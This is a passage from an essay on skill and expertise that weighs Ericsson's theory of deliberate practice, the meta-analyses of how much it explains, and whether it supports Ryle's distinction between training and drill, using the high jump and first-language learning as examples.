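One possible explanation is that experts have practised differently as well as longer. The psychologist Anders Ericsson (2006) argues that doing routine work competently may not make people any better at it, and that further improvement depends on deliberate efforts to change particular aspects of a performance. He called such efforts deliberate practice. In its strict form, a teacher sets an exercise that targets a specific weakness and is just beyond what the student can do. The student repeats it, using feedback to adjust each attempt.

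A violinist who plays a whole concerto every evening is mostly repeating what she can already do. In deliberate practice, she repeats something in order to change it. For example, she might take the one bar where she always plays a note flat, slow it down, listen to each attempt and change how her hand moves up the string.

Du and colleagues connect this with their view that practice automates an action step by step. In their interpretation, repeating an automatic step improves it a little, but a larger improvement may require performing it differently. The performer has to make the step deliberate again, change it, and practise the new version until it becomes automatic. Du and colleagues suggest that expertise comes from repeating this cycle many times, and that coaches matter partly because they notice bad habits before they become hard to break.

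Their example is the high jump, where athletes gave up the straddle for the Fosbury flop. A straddle jumper runs up in a straight line, takes off from the foot nearer the bar and rolls over it face down. A flop jumper finishes her run on a curve, takes off from the foot further from the bar and goes over backwards. Suppose a jumper clears 1.80 m with the straddle and gains about a centimetre a year. If she learns the flop, she can keep the same takeoff foot but must approach from the other side. She has to count her steps, which she hasn't done for years, and think about the curve, and at first she clears only 1.60 m. After eight months she is back at 1.80 m and no longer counts. After two years she clears 1.88 m, while the straddle would have taken her to about 1.82 m.

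For eight months, the flop gives her worse results than the straddle. If she repeated whatever had worked best, she would return to the straddle after her first few attempts. She continues because she or her coach believes the flop will eventually take her higher. This supports the intellectualist claim that knowledge helps experts improve, but it doesn't show that knowledge guides the jump once the new technique is automatic.

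The cycle is a plausible interpretation, but Du and colleagues offer no experiment that follows a skill through all its stages. It is unclear, for example, whether rebuilding a step removes the old version or only overrides it. If the old version survives, the jumper should sometimes start her run from the wrong side when she is tired or in a hurry, much as people pressed old keys when they had too little time.

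### How much does deliberate practice explain?

People disagreed about whether practice or talent makes an expert long before anyone spoke of deliberate practice. Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016) recall that in 1930 the behaviourist John Watson guaranteed that he could train any infant to become any type of specialist, whatever the child's talents. Ericsson gathered more careful evidence in 1993, when he and two colleagues asked violinists at a Berlin music academy to estimate how much they had practised alone since childhood. By age 18, the best violinists had practised for about 7,400 hours on average, compared with 5,300 for good violinists and 3,400 for students training to become music teachers.

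In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of this kind. They found that deliberate practice accounted for about a quarter of the variance in performance in games and about a fifth in music and sport, but only around 5% in education and 1% or less in professions. A quarter of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. People who had practised one standard deviation more than the mean would therefore perform, on average, half a standard deviation above the mean, though many would do much better or worse than that.

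Ericsson replied that many of the studies had not measured deliberate practice. They counted activities such as group training, in which nobody had designed exercises for the individual. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the studies that came closer to his definition and found that practice accounted for 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error.

Measurement error can explain a correction that large. People make mistakes when they estimate how many hours they practised ten years ago, and these mistakes weaken the observed link between practice and performance. The observed share of variance is roughly the true share multiplied by the reliability of each measure. If the true share is 50%, and reliability is 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, the observed share will be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. However, the corrected figure is only as accurate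 as the reliability estimates, and a strict definition leaves fewer studies to analyse.

Even a perfect measurement would not prove that practice caused the differences, because children who learn quickly may enjoy practising more and find better teachers. Practice can also matter a lot even when it explains little of the variance. In a later meta-analysis, Macnamara and colleagues found that deliberate practice explained only about 1% of the variance among elite athletes. All elite athletes have practised a great deal, so other differences decide who wins.

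Deliberate practice seems to be important but far from the whole explanation. These studies measured how well people performed, not how well they adapted. A high chess rating probably reflects some flexibility, but a fast time in a swimming race may not. A meta-analysis of such studies therefore cannot show that deliberate practice protects experts against rigidity.

### Does this vindicate Ryle?

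Deliberate practice looks much like what Ryle called training, as opposed to drill. If Ericsson is right that repetition alone eventually stops making people better, then Ryle was right that learning a skill takes more than repetition.

But Du and colleagues' cycle ends with repetition that makes the new version automatic. The jumper who has understood the flop still has to do it hundreds of times. Drill is therefore part of acquiring the skill, as Ryle allowed, and an expert stays flexible by being able to interrupt it when it no longer helps.

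The finger-sequence experiment raises a different difficulty, because the bad groupings came from the experimenters' instructions, not from thoughtless repetition. Eight other people, who were given no instructions about groups, began with groupings closer to the bad ones but moved towards the good ones as they practised. So instruction can create a rigid habit, and people can improve a movement without a teacher. Ryle could answer that the experimenters imposed the groupings without explaining or criticising them, which is closer to drill than to training. That is reasonable, but it means that the presence of a teacher does not distinguish training from drill.

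A first language is a harder case for the view that skill requires deliberate practice, because almost all children learn to speak fluently without being set grammar exercises. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents' approval depended more on whether a child's statement was true than on whether it was grammatical. Yet speaking is among the most flexible things people do. A five-year-old can use familiar words to say something she has never heard, change it halfway through, and explain it differently to her baby brother.

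Children do practise in some sense. In the 1960s the linguist Ruth Weir published recordings of her two-year-old son alone in his cot at night, repeating phrases and changing one word at a time. This resembles a language exercise, but he was probably playing rather than trying to correct a weakness. Ericsson could also say that his theory concerns exceptional performance, and that a novelist or an interpreter needs deliberate practice even though an ordinary speaker does not. He would be right to limit his theory, but Ryle's claim was about skills in general. Children learn to speak without much training in Ryle's sense. They do show a readiness to correct their mistakes, as when a three-year-old says "I goed, I went", and Ryle also took this readiness to be a mark of skill.

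Human beings may be specially prepared to learn language, so conclusions about language may not apply to playing the violin. Even a first language becomes rigid in some respects. Adults who grew up speaking only Japanese can say whatever they like in Japanese, but they usually find it hard to hear the difference between English "r" and "l". Many of them improve when they listen to many recorded words and learn after each one whether they identified it correctly. They needed no such exercises to learn the sounds of Japanese. For this skill at least, deliberate practice seems to matter more for changing the skill once it has settled than for acquiring it.
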